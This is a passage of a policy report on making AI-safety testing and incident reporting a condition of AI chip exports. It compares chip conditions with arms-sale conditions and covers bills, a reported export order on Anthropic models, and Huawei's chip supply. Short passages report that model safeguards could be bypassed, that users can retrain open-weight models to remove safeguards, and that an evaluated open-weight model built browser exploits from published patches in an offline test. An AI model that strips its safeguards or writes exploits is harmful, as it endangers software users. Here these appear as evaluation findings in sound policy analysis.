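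Fear of this could lead buyers to choose Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, according to an argument in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The threat is limited while Huawei's chips are worse and scarcer than Nvidia's. Exporters could also reward buyers for accepting security features. Under rebuilding.tech's plan, companies in countries with a high risk of smuggling could buy only 200 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, but up to 1,700 if the chips had approved security features. Buyers that disliked being tracked could still buy ordinary chips up to the lower limit.

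## Proposals to make AI safety a condition of chip exports

A chip can report roughly where it is, but not whether the model running on it is dangerous. A government that wants to make AI safer through chip exports would therefore have to place duties on the companies that use the chips, or on those companies' governments. Researchers have suggested several ways to do this, but the United States has adopted none. The nearest example is still the private agreement between Microsoft and G42. Congress is close to passing the AI OVERWATCH Act, which covers chip exports, but its terms are about security and American supply.

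### Rewards for chips with built-in safeguards

Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress wrote the rebuilding.tech plan to raise import limits for chips with approved security features. The manufacturer would apply to BIS for a "High Security" certificate for each chip design. It would have to show that the features work, for instance by paying outsiders to attack them, and BIS could withdraw the certificate later. Burga cites as precedent a 2016 rule that exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if the sender encrypted it to a high standard. All the major American cloud companies now offer services that meet that standard.

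A chip could qualify by showing where it is or by becoming much less useful for forbidden activities. For example, its connections to other chips could slow down so that nobody could train a large model on it. The second option is closer to AI safety, but slow connections would limit a hospital's model as much as a weapons laboratory's. The chip can limit how much training a developer does, but it can't verify that the developer tested the result. The incident reports in Burga's plan also concern tampering with chips, not accidents with AI.

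The plan also has a practical problem, because Burga wanted to amend the exception for small orders in the AI Diffusion Rule and BIS has since repealed most of that rule.

Manufacturers may not need a reward to add tracking. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 30 November Nvidia said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to adopt its tracking software.

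### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and co-authors, proposes that an international organisation set minimum standards for regulating AI, check whether each government enforces them, and certify the countries that do. Participating countries would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. International bodies for aviation and shipping already review national regulators in a similar way.

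Under this scheme, foreign inspectors would check whether the UAE had a regulator that examined G42's models, so they would not have to examine the models themselves. A national regulator can demand documents and impose fines under its own law, which a foreign exporter usually can't do.

The main difficulty is getting members to cut trade with an important partner that fails its review. The United States kept selling weapons to the UAE after concluding that the UAE had broken its assurance about Sudan, and certification would not remove the interests behind that decision. The United States would also need to pass the review.

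Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) offers importers more in return, since member countries would get access to the technology as well as duties. They would regulate their own frontier AI (the most capable models), share the benefits of safe AI widely, and coordinate their export controls so that countries outside the group could not undercut its rules. The name refers to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries.

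But the nuclear precedent includes a serious failure, in which India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The proposal also depends on the United States accepting binding rules for its own developers, which it has so far avoided at the federal level.

### The Gulf deals as leverage

Some analysts wanted to use the chip deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia to win concessions. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* proposes that the Gulf states limit their investments in Chinese AI, replace some Chinese cloud services and pay for AI infrastructure in the United States.

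The article also gives an example of how little a narrow promise can achieve. G42 sold its stakes in Chinese companies, but control of those stakes passed to a new investment vehicle under the same Emirati national security adviser who controls G42.

None of these demands would require anyone to test a model. American negotiators could add a safety obligation, but it would compete with their other demands, and they have put Chinese ties and investment first. They also gave up much of their leverage in July 2026, when BIS let G42 buy chips without a licence. Their next good opportunity is April 2027, when that permission expires unless BIS extends it.

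Another option is to rent out computing power instead of selling chips, as AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) recommends. American cloud companies could check their customers and watch for very large training runs that might need extra safeguards. They could also cut off service immediately, which is a much stronger penalty than refusing the next delivery of chips. A government that wants its own AI industry may not accept this risk.

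### The AI OVERWATCH Act

*Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act borrows from congressional review of arms sales. BIS would have to notify two committees at least 30 days before licensing chips like the H200 for China or another "country of concern". Congress could block the sale in that time by passing a joint resolution. BIS would have to refuse every licence for more powerful chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed this version 42 to 2 in January 2026.

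Members of Congress have used the arms procedure to introduce about 300 resolutions against sales, but none has stopped a sale, because the president can veto them. Khawam thinks Congress has more influence before the formal notice. The State Department shows the committees a planned sale in confidence, and generally waits if a senior member objects. But it can go ahead anyway, as it did in February 2025 with $8 billion of arms for Israel. Khawam doubts that such cooperation would develop over chips under an administration that opposes the bill.

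The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April, would require 30 days' notice but contains no special procedure for a resolution. BIS would have to send the committees each proposed licence with all its conditions. It would also have to certify that there were "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" to stop the buyer from supporting a country of concern's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. The committees would see the kind of conditions that the Commerce Department has not published for the UAE, but the requirement would not cover the UAE itself because it is not a country of concern.

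The Senate text would also exempt trusted American companies from licensing for chips they keep under their control abroad, except in China and other arms-embargoed countries. Those companies would have to maintain security standards, run know-your-customer checks and complete yearly audits or attestations, but they would not have to test models or report accidents.

Senator Jim Banks' office announced in July that the AI OVERWATCH Act was in the Senate's annual defence bill (*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). An article republished by the office (2026) says that this version shortened the ban on the most advanced chips from two years to 18 months. Faisal reports that Senator Tim Scott's endorsement on 3 December was the last approval supporters needed to attach the bill to the final defence package, and that Congress would have 30 days to block other licences.

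It was still not law in early December. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes one advocate of tighter rules who saw up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass.

### What the Export Control Reform Act allows

BIS can already attach conditions to chip licences under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but those conditions should serve the purposes named in the Act. Those purposes include preventing exports from being used for weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, military programmes that pose a threat, or deliberate disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act also allows controls that preserve American military superiority or carry out foreign policy, including the protection of human rights.

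AI safety is not on the list, but some safety requirements would serve purposes that are. BIS would have a good argument for requiring tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons or attack a power grid. It would have a weaker argument for requiring reports of accidents, such as a medical chatbot giving dangerous advice. That requirement would probably have to rest on foreign policy, which is a broad but not unlimited purpose. Since 2024, American courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

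The Act exempts most BIS decisions from the usual rules on judicial review, so a company might struggle to challenge a condition even if its legal basis was doubtful. Congress could remove the doubt by adding safety testing and incident reporting to the Act's purposes.

### The order that withdrew two models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to deal with a reported safety problem in AI models. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it shut the models down for everyone.

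Another company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and common to other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls within days, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* (Addington, 2026) reported on 1 July that Fable 5 would return to public use that day.

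The legal basis was unusual. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the order:

- a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security
- a rule that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia

The law firm says that BIS had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology, or treated access to a model over a network as an export. The firm also found no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to restrict all foreigners worldwide. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

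The order appears to have got results in under three weeks, much faster than any arms condition examined here. Anthropic had lost the use of products it was already selling, not just future supplies. But the department had not published a standard that the models had failed or had to meet. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it did not follow a formal test or an agreed threshold. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law (EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes its statement).

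Later in June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to organisations that the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for frontier models, which it has not released. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) and *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) both describe the result as licensing in practice. But the executive order behind the framework disclaims mandatory licensing, and Just Security argues that the order could not lawfully have created such a system without a basis in statute.

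These events weaken the claim that export law can't be used for AI safety. They also show what happens when officials use export law without a written standard, which a condition on chip exports could provide.

### One duty written out in full

The table turns a single duty into a complete licence condition. The numbers are illustrative starting points.

| Part | Term |
| --- | --- |
| Covered party | Any foreign company operating exported AI chips with a combined TPP of 160 million or more, about 10,000 H200s. It must put the same duties in its contracts with customers who train models on them. |
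| Covered models | Models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and later versions that have had further training |
| Testing standard | Before anyone outside the developer can use the model, it must pass tests named in the licence. These measure how much it helps with biological or chemical weapons and with attacks on critical infrastructure. |
| Serious incident | An event in which the model contributed to a death or at least $10 million of damage, or in which someone stole its weights |
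| Evidence | Test results, computing records, and logs of changes and incidents, which the company keeps for five years. Refusal to produce them is a breach. |
| Inspector | A laboratory accredited by both governments, which they assign at random and pay from a licence fee |
| Deadlines | Test report 30 days before release; notice of an incident within 72 hours of learning about it; full account within 30 days |
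| Penalties | Late paperwork: 30 days to correct it. Untested release or hidden incident: new chip deliveries stop automatically until the company complies. False records or a second serious breach: no new chips or technical support for a year. |
| Appeal | A panel with one member from each government and a chair acceptable to both decides within 45 days. Deliveries stay suspended until then. |

Ten thousand H200s running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed would take nearly ten months to perform 10²⁶ operations. The threshold therefore covers operators that could train a model with that much compute in less than a year, and leaves out most universities and small companies.

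Several terms are designed to avoid failures seen in arms monitoring. The penalty for an untested release is automatic because American officials have often not acted against important buyers. The company cannot choose its own inspector or gain by withholding records. The two tests stay close to the purposes in the Export Control Reform Act, though the duty to report incidents goes somewhat beyond them.

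### Where the wording could fail

If criminals broke into a hospital network using code that a chatbot partly wrote, the company behind the chatbot could argue that the criminals would have succeeded without it, so the model did not "contribute" to the damage. A better rule would borrow the standard in the Leahy laws and require a report whenever the company has credible information that someone used the model in an attack.

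The 72-hour deadline runs from when the company learns of an incident, so a company that avoids looking for incidents will have little to report. The condition could require a public channel for complaints and start the 72 hours when a detailed complaint arrives.

A developer could also stop a training run at 9 × 10²⁵ operations. Tech Policy Press calls computing power a screen for risk, not a definition of it, because better algorithms and cheap further training can make a smaller model more capable. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes a similar point about DeepSeek, which released a competitive model despite limits on its hardware. The inspector could be allowed to call in a smaller model that seemed dangerous, but similarly vague wording has led to disputes over arms sales. One compromise is to let the inspector test any model that scores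 higher than a named, already covered model on the same tests.

Models with published weights need stricter testing. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) notes that developers lose control of a model once its weights are public. Users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so the laboratory should try to do the same before release. By the time an incident is reported, it would be too late to withdraw the model.

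Even a well-written condition would miss some dangerous models. A company could use an untested model internally for months without releasing it, or train one on chips from another supplier.

### The exporter's own companies

The United States would struggle to defend this condition while its own companies faced no equivalent requirement. A 2025 California law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but it does not require independent testing before release. The federal framework is secret and officially voluntary. It also excludes models with published weights, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Under the condition, G42 would have to submit a model with published weights to an outside laboratory, while an American competitor would not have to.

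G42 could reasonably conclude that the condition was meant to slow it down. Other governments would then have less reason to help with inspections, and an American threat to stop deliveries would look like trade policy.

The simplest remedy is for the condition to take effect only once US law imposes the same duty at home. Constitutional law complicates this. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether model weights count as protected speech, and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. Foreign companies operating abroad generally can't claim those protections, so Congress may find it legally easier to regulate G42 than an American developer.

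The exporting government could also accept compliance with equivalent foreign law. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. A European operator could then show the same records to its own regulator and to BIS.

### Objections from sellers, opponents of sales and importers

People who want to sell chips to friendly countries with few or no conditions worry about losing the market to China. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the United States must make it "just as easy to export the American AI stack" as China does with Huawei chips and DeepSeek models. On this view, every test or inspection makes the Chinese offer more attractive. AI Frontiers replied in December 2025 that Huawei could not make enough chips to meet demand in China and was not yet exporting any. This suggests that the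 United States could impose some conditions now, but that its leverage will fall as Chinese production grows.

Supporters of denying chips to China think conditions would be useless there. Chris McGuire argued that no policy on selling AI chips to China could be permissive, enforceable and protective of national security at once, according to Khawam. Scott said at a December hearing that the door to China "must be slammed shut" (Mollman (2026), *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). David Feith, a former US official, also told the Senate that export controls are important for preserving American advantages (Feith (2026)). McGuire's objection would apply to a safety obligation too, because China would be unlikely to let an American-accredited laboratory examine its companies' models. The objection is much weaker for countries that already accept American inspectors.

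Importers could reasonably object that a foreign government would decide which models they can release. Chatham House argues that American policy has become so unpredictable that US-aligned countries should be careful about relying on AI systems they don't control. The Anthropic order supports this argument, since foreign customers lost two models overnight over a dispute they had no part in. Chatham House still favours governing access to powerful AI, but through arrangements that several countries share.

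The joint laboratory and appeal panel would give importers some control over how officials apply the model condition. But the United States could still stop the chip shipments for an unrelated reason, and a government worried about that might prefer a less capable supplier.

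## Where the comparison between weapons and AI compute holds and fails

The record on weapons is a guide to AI chips only if chip exporters and buyers are in a similar position to those in the arms trade. The table answers the same five questions for every case, including whether the condition was clear and whether the buyer had another supplier. Some answers are judgement calls, especially where governments have kept terms or findings secret.

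| Case | Clear? | Visible? | Proved? | Exporter acted? | Other supplier? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guatemala's Jeeps | Yes | Yes | Yes, for 2018 | Yes, stopped further supply | Unclear |
| Coalition air strikes in Yemen | No | Yes, to outsiders | Rarely | Suspended some sales without finding a breach | Partly |
| Israeli strikes in Gaza | No | Yes | Rarely | Withheld one shipment without finding a breach | Not for aircraft |
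| Germany's Swiss ammunition | Yes | Yes | No breach | Not needed | Yes |
| Polish resale of Swiss ammunition | Yes | Yes, to the press | Yes | Yes, banned the firm | Unclear |
| Emirati weapons in Yemen, Libya and Sudan | Yes | Yes, to outsiders | Mostly | No lasting penalty | Yes |
| South Korea's missile ceiling | Yes | Partly | No known breach | Not needed | Not for its defence |
| Pakistan's F-16 bases | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sent a letter | Partly |
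| Pakistan's Harpoons | Unclear | Partly | No | Protested in private | Yes |
| Ukraine's altered rocket launchers | Yes | Limit built in | No known breach | Yes, before delivery | Partly |
| Turkey in Cyprus | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, an embargo | Partly |
| Turkey's purchase of the S-400 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, withheld the F-35 | Not for stealth fighters |
| Canadian cameras on Turkish drones | Clear enough for Canada | Yes | Yes, in Canada's view | Yes, cancelled permits | Yes |
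| G42's chips | Partly, most terms are secret | Chinese equipment yes, unsafe models no | No known breach | Not tested | Not of the same quality |
| H200s in China | Mostly | Hardly | No public finding | Not tested | Partly |
| Large-scale rental to Chinese companies | Yes | Depends on customer checks | Too early | Too early | Partly |

Exporters penalised a breach in five of these cases, counting the S-400 case, in which Turkey defied an American demand rather than a term of sale. In all five, the rule was fairly clear and the breach was public. But Pakistan moved its jets to unapproved bases and the UAE apparently armed the RSF, and exporters kept supplying both. A clear rule and a visible breach therefore seem necessary for a penalty, but far from sufficient.

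Who the buyer was seems to explain much of the rest. Guatemala and the Polish firm were small customers. Turkey was an important ally, but Congress imposed the Cyprus embargo against the president's wishes, and the S-400 threatened to expose secrets of a jet that American pilots also fly. Canada's decision on the cameras fits this pattern less well. Sixteen public cases can't establish a rule, because buyers that kept their promises rarely make the news.

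The American government's reason to act on an unsafe AI model would depend on whom the model harmed. If it harmed only people in the buyer's region, the government would have about as much reason to act as it had over Yemen. If criminals used it against American hospitals, the pressure to act would be much greater.

### Weaknesses that both kinds of condition share

Nobody has publicly shown that G42 broke a promise, so the United States has not yet had to choose between enforcing a chip condition and keeping an important buyer. But the incentives look similar to those in arms sales. The UAE offers military help and investment, and some officials measure success by sales. AI Frontiers quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI: "Winning the AI race = market share." An official who believes that will be slow to cut off a large customer.

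Arms transfer conditions and AI compute export conditions also share a tendency toward vague wording. BIS has asked for "safe and secure use" and "rigorous" customer checks without defining either, and a buyer could defend almost any conduct under such terms. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed past attempts to restrain weapons and found that complete bans, such as those on landmines and chemical weapons, have generally held better in wartime than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances, such as those on bombing from the air. They note that American and Soviet negotiators made very complicated treaties work, but those treaties had only two parties and limited what each side built in peacetime. Treaties between rivals differ from terms of sale, so the lesson applies only loosely, but it suggests that "no release without a test report"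 would hold up better than "responsible use".

Inspectors also find it easier to check what a buyer has than how the buyer uses it, and the American government recently gave up part of its effort to monitor use. In December 2025 the State Department told GAO that it no longer implements the Civilian Harm Incident Response Guidance, its procedure for handling reports that a partner had harmed civilians with American weapons. The department said that no statute required the procedure and that the procedure would not have enough resources to work. In January 2026 it said that it still tracks such incidents to inform its reviews of arms transfers. The procedure had lasted less than two and a half years, while the law still requires the monitoring programme under which officials count missiles. A safety obligation for chips set only in agency guidance could disappear in the same way.

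Even counts of computing power are incomplete. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China is using its chips without something like a know-your-customer scheme.

### When a breach pays

A simple model shows how these weaknesses combine. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented. A buyer complies if

G < p × q × L

where G is what it gains from a breach, p is the chance that the exporter can prove the breach, q is the chance that the exporter acts once it has proof, and L is what the buyer loses if it does. Suppose G is 100 and L is 2,000, so that the penalty is 20 times the gain.

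| Situation | p | q | Expected loss | Does the breach pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exporter often has proof but rarely acts | 0.5 | 0.02 | 20 | Yes |
| Same exporter with much better inspections | 0.9 | 0.02 | 36 | Yes |
| Better inspections and a firmer exporter | 0.9 | 0.06 | 108 | No |
| Hidden misuse, exporter acts half the time | 0.1 | 0.5 | 100 | Breaks even |
| Hidden misuse, automatic penalty | 0.1 | 1 | 200 | No |

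Better inspections alone achieve little here. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 adds only 16 to the expected loss, and the buyer still gains from the breach unless q exceeds about 0.056. For hidden misuse, which the exporter can prove only one time in ten, q has to exceed 0.5. Few exporters in the first table look that reliable when the buyer matters to them. An automatic penalty would help most with hidden misuse, because raising q to nearly 1 lets the exporter deter a breach even if it would seldom catch one.

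The model treats the size of the penalty (L) and the chance that the exporter imposes it (q) as independent, which makes large threats look more effective than they are. The largest penalties also harm the exporter most, so it is less likely to impose them. With p at 0.5, a penalty of 500 that the exporter imposes half the time gives an expected loss of 125, about six times the expected loss from the 2,000 penalty that it imposes 2 percent of the time. A fine or a three-month pause in deliveries could therefore deter more than a complete cut-off.

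False accusations also weaken deterrence. If an honest buyer has a 3 percent chance of facing a false accusation that looks like proof, complying no longer keeps it safe, and deterrence depends on the difference between p and 0.03. For the hidden misuse above, q would then have to exceed about 0.71 instead of 0.5. This is a problem for any condition that relies on power-use readings, which often produce false alarms.

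It is tempting to take q from GAO's audit, since the State Department reported three violations to Congress while the Defense Department's list held 158 incidents. Three out of 158 is 1.9 percent, almost exactly the 0.02 in the example. But the fraction does not measure q, for several reasons:

- The 158 are suspicions, and only 32 had a clear finding. The right denominator is the number of proved violations, which nobody has published.
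- A report to Congress is not a penalty, and none of the three triggered the legal ban on future transfers.
- The list mixes trivial and serious incidents. An exporter that ignores a wrong lock on a storage door might still act on a stolen missile.
- The list is incomplete, and information reaches it unevenly. In 17 cases, GAO found, the State Department heard of an incident more than a month after the Defense Department's arms sales agency did. In another, officials spent over a year gathering facts before anyone told State.

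If investigators had proved only 10 serious violations and the government had punished three, q would be 0.3. The audit shows that American officials often fail to follow up, but it doesn't measure how often they act once a violation is proved.

### Why use is harder to police with chips

One feature of AI compute that lowers p is that a company can rent chips in another country. AI Frontiers reports that the Chinese companies ByteDance and Alibaba use large volumes of American chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in South-East Asia. The company that made the promise may therefore know little about how its chips are used. It can put the exporter's terms in its contracts, but each extra layer of customers adds another party for the exporter to check.

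A bigger problem is that a developer can share its model weights and still keep them. An inspector who counts a government's missiles will notice if one has been given away, but counting a developer's chips won't reveal that it has shared its weights. The exporter also can't undo the transfer by stopping chip deliveries, because the recipients can run the weights on other chips.

Anyone who already has an open-weight model's weights can use it to attempt cyberattacks, whatever happens to the developer's supply of chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI's researchers gave a widely available open-weight model, GLM 5.3, the task of attacking recent versions of the Firefox browser. The model worked backwards from published security fixes, which not all users install right away, and built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each. The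 attacks could have stolen files from a user who visited one of the model's web pages. The researchers ran the test offline and could not repeat the result with Chrome.

If someone used such an attack, investigators might find the malicious web page, but unlike a bomb fragment with a serial number, the page does not show which model wrote it or whose chips the model ran on. The best evidence would be in the logs of the company that ran the model, but the company may have deleted them or never kept any. This is another reason for the model condition to treat a refusal to produce records as a breach.

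AI compute also has mostly civilian uses. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and point out that engineers in private companies develop most AI. A ban on spare parts for fighter jets mainly hurts an air force, but a halt in chip deliveries to a national cloud company would also hurt the hospitals, banks and universities that rent from it. An exporter might reasonably hesitate to halt deliveries over one customer's misconduct, and that hesitation also lowers q. Suspending only that customer would be fairer, if the exporter could identify it.

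### No agreed standard of safe AI

An arms exporter can at least judge a buyer against the law of war, which states have developed over more than a century. American officials struggled to apply that law in Gaza mostly because they lacked facts about particular strikes.

An exporter enforcing "safe AI" would have the same trouble establishing facts as an arms exporter, but no comparable body of law to apply. Suppose G42 asked a laboratory to assess whether G42's new model was safe. The laboratory would first have to decide which dangers count. Most lists would include help with biological weapons, but governments disagree about political speech, surveillance and advice to teenagers. The laboratory would then need a test and a pass mark. One laboratory might ask the model exam questions about viruses, while another might measure how far novices got with a harmless experiment when using the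 model. The same model could pass the first test and fail the second, and neither result would determine how much risk is acceptable.

The EU's AI Act provides part of a standard for foreign buyers, but they cannot use the American framework as a standard because it is secret.

The law of war also has the advantage of binding both sides. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that reciprocity was the key to compliance. Once one side broke a rule, the other nearly always broke it too. A condition on chip exports is not reciprocal unless American developers accept the same duties.

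Rules that people can break by accident are hard to keep. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities for a time. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. A duty to release only safe models could also be broken by accident, because a careful developer can still miss a dangerous ability. Developers have much more control over whether they run a named test, keep the results and report an incident on time. Requiring these steps also takes less agreement about what "safe" means, although somebody still has to choose the test.

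### Where chips give the exporter more control

Other features of AI compute help the exporter. A company can hide a few hundred chips in an ordinary building, but the largest clusters need so much power and cooling that researchers can track them in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia building by building. It judged that the first building was running in June 2025, based partly on coloured smears that moving cooling-tower fans had left in a satellite image. It estimated that by August 2026 the site drew 170 megawatts and held the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100s.

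That estimate depends on assumptions about which chips are inside and how full the racks are, and it does not show what the chips are doing. Smaller sites would be harder to spot. Ten thousand H200s, the threshold in the model condition, would have only about half the computing power of Horinger's first building.

Few AI computing sites are very large, and most of those are in one country. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The remaining 18 percent or so is in a manageable number of places to inspect. But this concentration also limits what export conditions can do for AI safety, because most of the computing power never leaves the United States.

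Unlike rifles, chips can also provide data about themselves, though so far this data is better for establishing their location than their use.

The exporter has most control when an American company runs the chips and rents them out. The cloud provider can cut off one customer immediately without affecting the others, and it can match the penalty to the offence, which makes the penalty easier to impose. Chatham House favours combining checks on who uses powerful systems through the cloud with limits on computing power and on the queries people can run, because an adversary would find it harder to get around all three. These measures don't work on chips that the buyer owns and runs itself.

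The current shortage of computing power also makes it easier to penalize buyers who break conditions. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, is growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. While the shortage lasts, Nvidia can probably sell a cancelled shipment to someone else, whereas an arms company that loses a fighter contract may wait years for another. Punishing a chip buyer should therefore cost American industry less, which removes one of the usual excuses for not doing it, although the political consequences of offending a partner remain.

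### How much it hurts to stop getting new chips

Future supply is worth more to a buyer if its existing equipment loses value quickly, and AI chips fall behind fast. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running AI agents grew even faster, because newer chips are much better at that work than you would expect from their raw speed.

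Suppose a company buys 100 units of computing power in one year and would have to buy 250 the next year and 625 the year after to keep up with this growth. If the exporter cuts it off after the first year, two years later it still has its original 100 units, about 90 percent less than the 975 it would have had.

Efficiency widens the gap further. In August 2026, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reported Nvidia's own measurements showing that its new Vera Rubin systems did up to 30 times as much work per megawatt as GB300 systems when running coding agents. The Commerce Department had approved the GB300 for G42 only nine months earlier. The 30-fold figure is the best result on one kind of task. Epoch AI cites a more general Nvidia claim of a 5.4-fold gain over the previous generation, which would still matter a great deal to a data centre with a fixed supply of electricity.

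However, old chips keep working. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) notes that Google's cloud switched off its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch, though they still worked. At one American research cluster, staff replaced only 0.36 percent of A100s and 0.82 percent of H100s a year. At the second rate, a buyer with 10,000 H100s would still have about 9,600 after five years. The H100 figure is based on 608 chips over 146 days and only two replacements, so the true rate could be quite different, but it would have to be many times higher to reduce the buyer's stock much.

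Weapons can depend more on their supplier than chips do. Turkey ran short of aircraft parts soon after the 1975 embargo began, but a chip buyer would hardly notice a cut-off in the first few months, at least if it could still get software updates.

Old chips can stay profitable too. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that the cloud company CoreWeave has signed contracts for its A100s that run into 2029. But *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) explains that a chip can be economically obsolete while it is still running, because rivals with newer chips can do the same work more cheaply. Investors disagree about how soon that happens. The investor Michael Burry thinks the big technology companies overstate how long their chips stay useful, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, says better software keeps old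 hardware productive for longer.

The threat of cutting off future chip sales works best on buyers that want to stay at the frontier, such as G42, which has to buy new chips every year or two. It works poorly on a buyer that already has enough chips for one dangerous project.

### Huawei as the other supplier

The threat also works only if the buyer can't replace American chips. In 2026 the main alternative, Huawei, is still far behind. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips this year and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its best, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei will produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

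The main bottleneck for Huawei's chip production is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to a chip. Export controls restrict China's access to foreign supplies, and Huawei has been using up its stockpile. If it had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei plans to launch two more chips in the first and third quarters of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). But Nvidia is improving too, and *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) expects Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

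These totals can mislead about a single buyer, though. G42's November 2025 allowance of 35,000 GB300s is roughly 120,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's figures for the chip, or about a seventh of what Huawei will make this year. China could supply that much to one favoured government if it were willing to leave its own companies short of chips. Huawei was not yet exporting AI chips in late 2025, but by September 2026 it was exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

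American leverage is weakest in China itself. Huawei's Eric Xu says its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's there (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026), though he was relying on the company's own data and Nvidia can sell very little in China. Chinese buyers would still gain a lot from American chips. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Buyers can also get smuggled chips. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, which is not far below Huawei's whole output for 2026.

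Huawei's chips are also a better substitute for running models than for training them. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of fast chips working together, and Huawei's weaker chips and less mature software are a serious handicap. For running a finished model, memory speed often matters more than calculation speed. If the newest version of the Ascend 950 costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers about as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300. A buyer that lost its American supply would struggle to train the next frontier model, but it could run a copied one on Huawei's chips without much difficulty.
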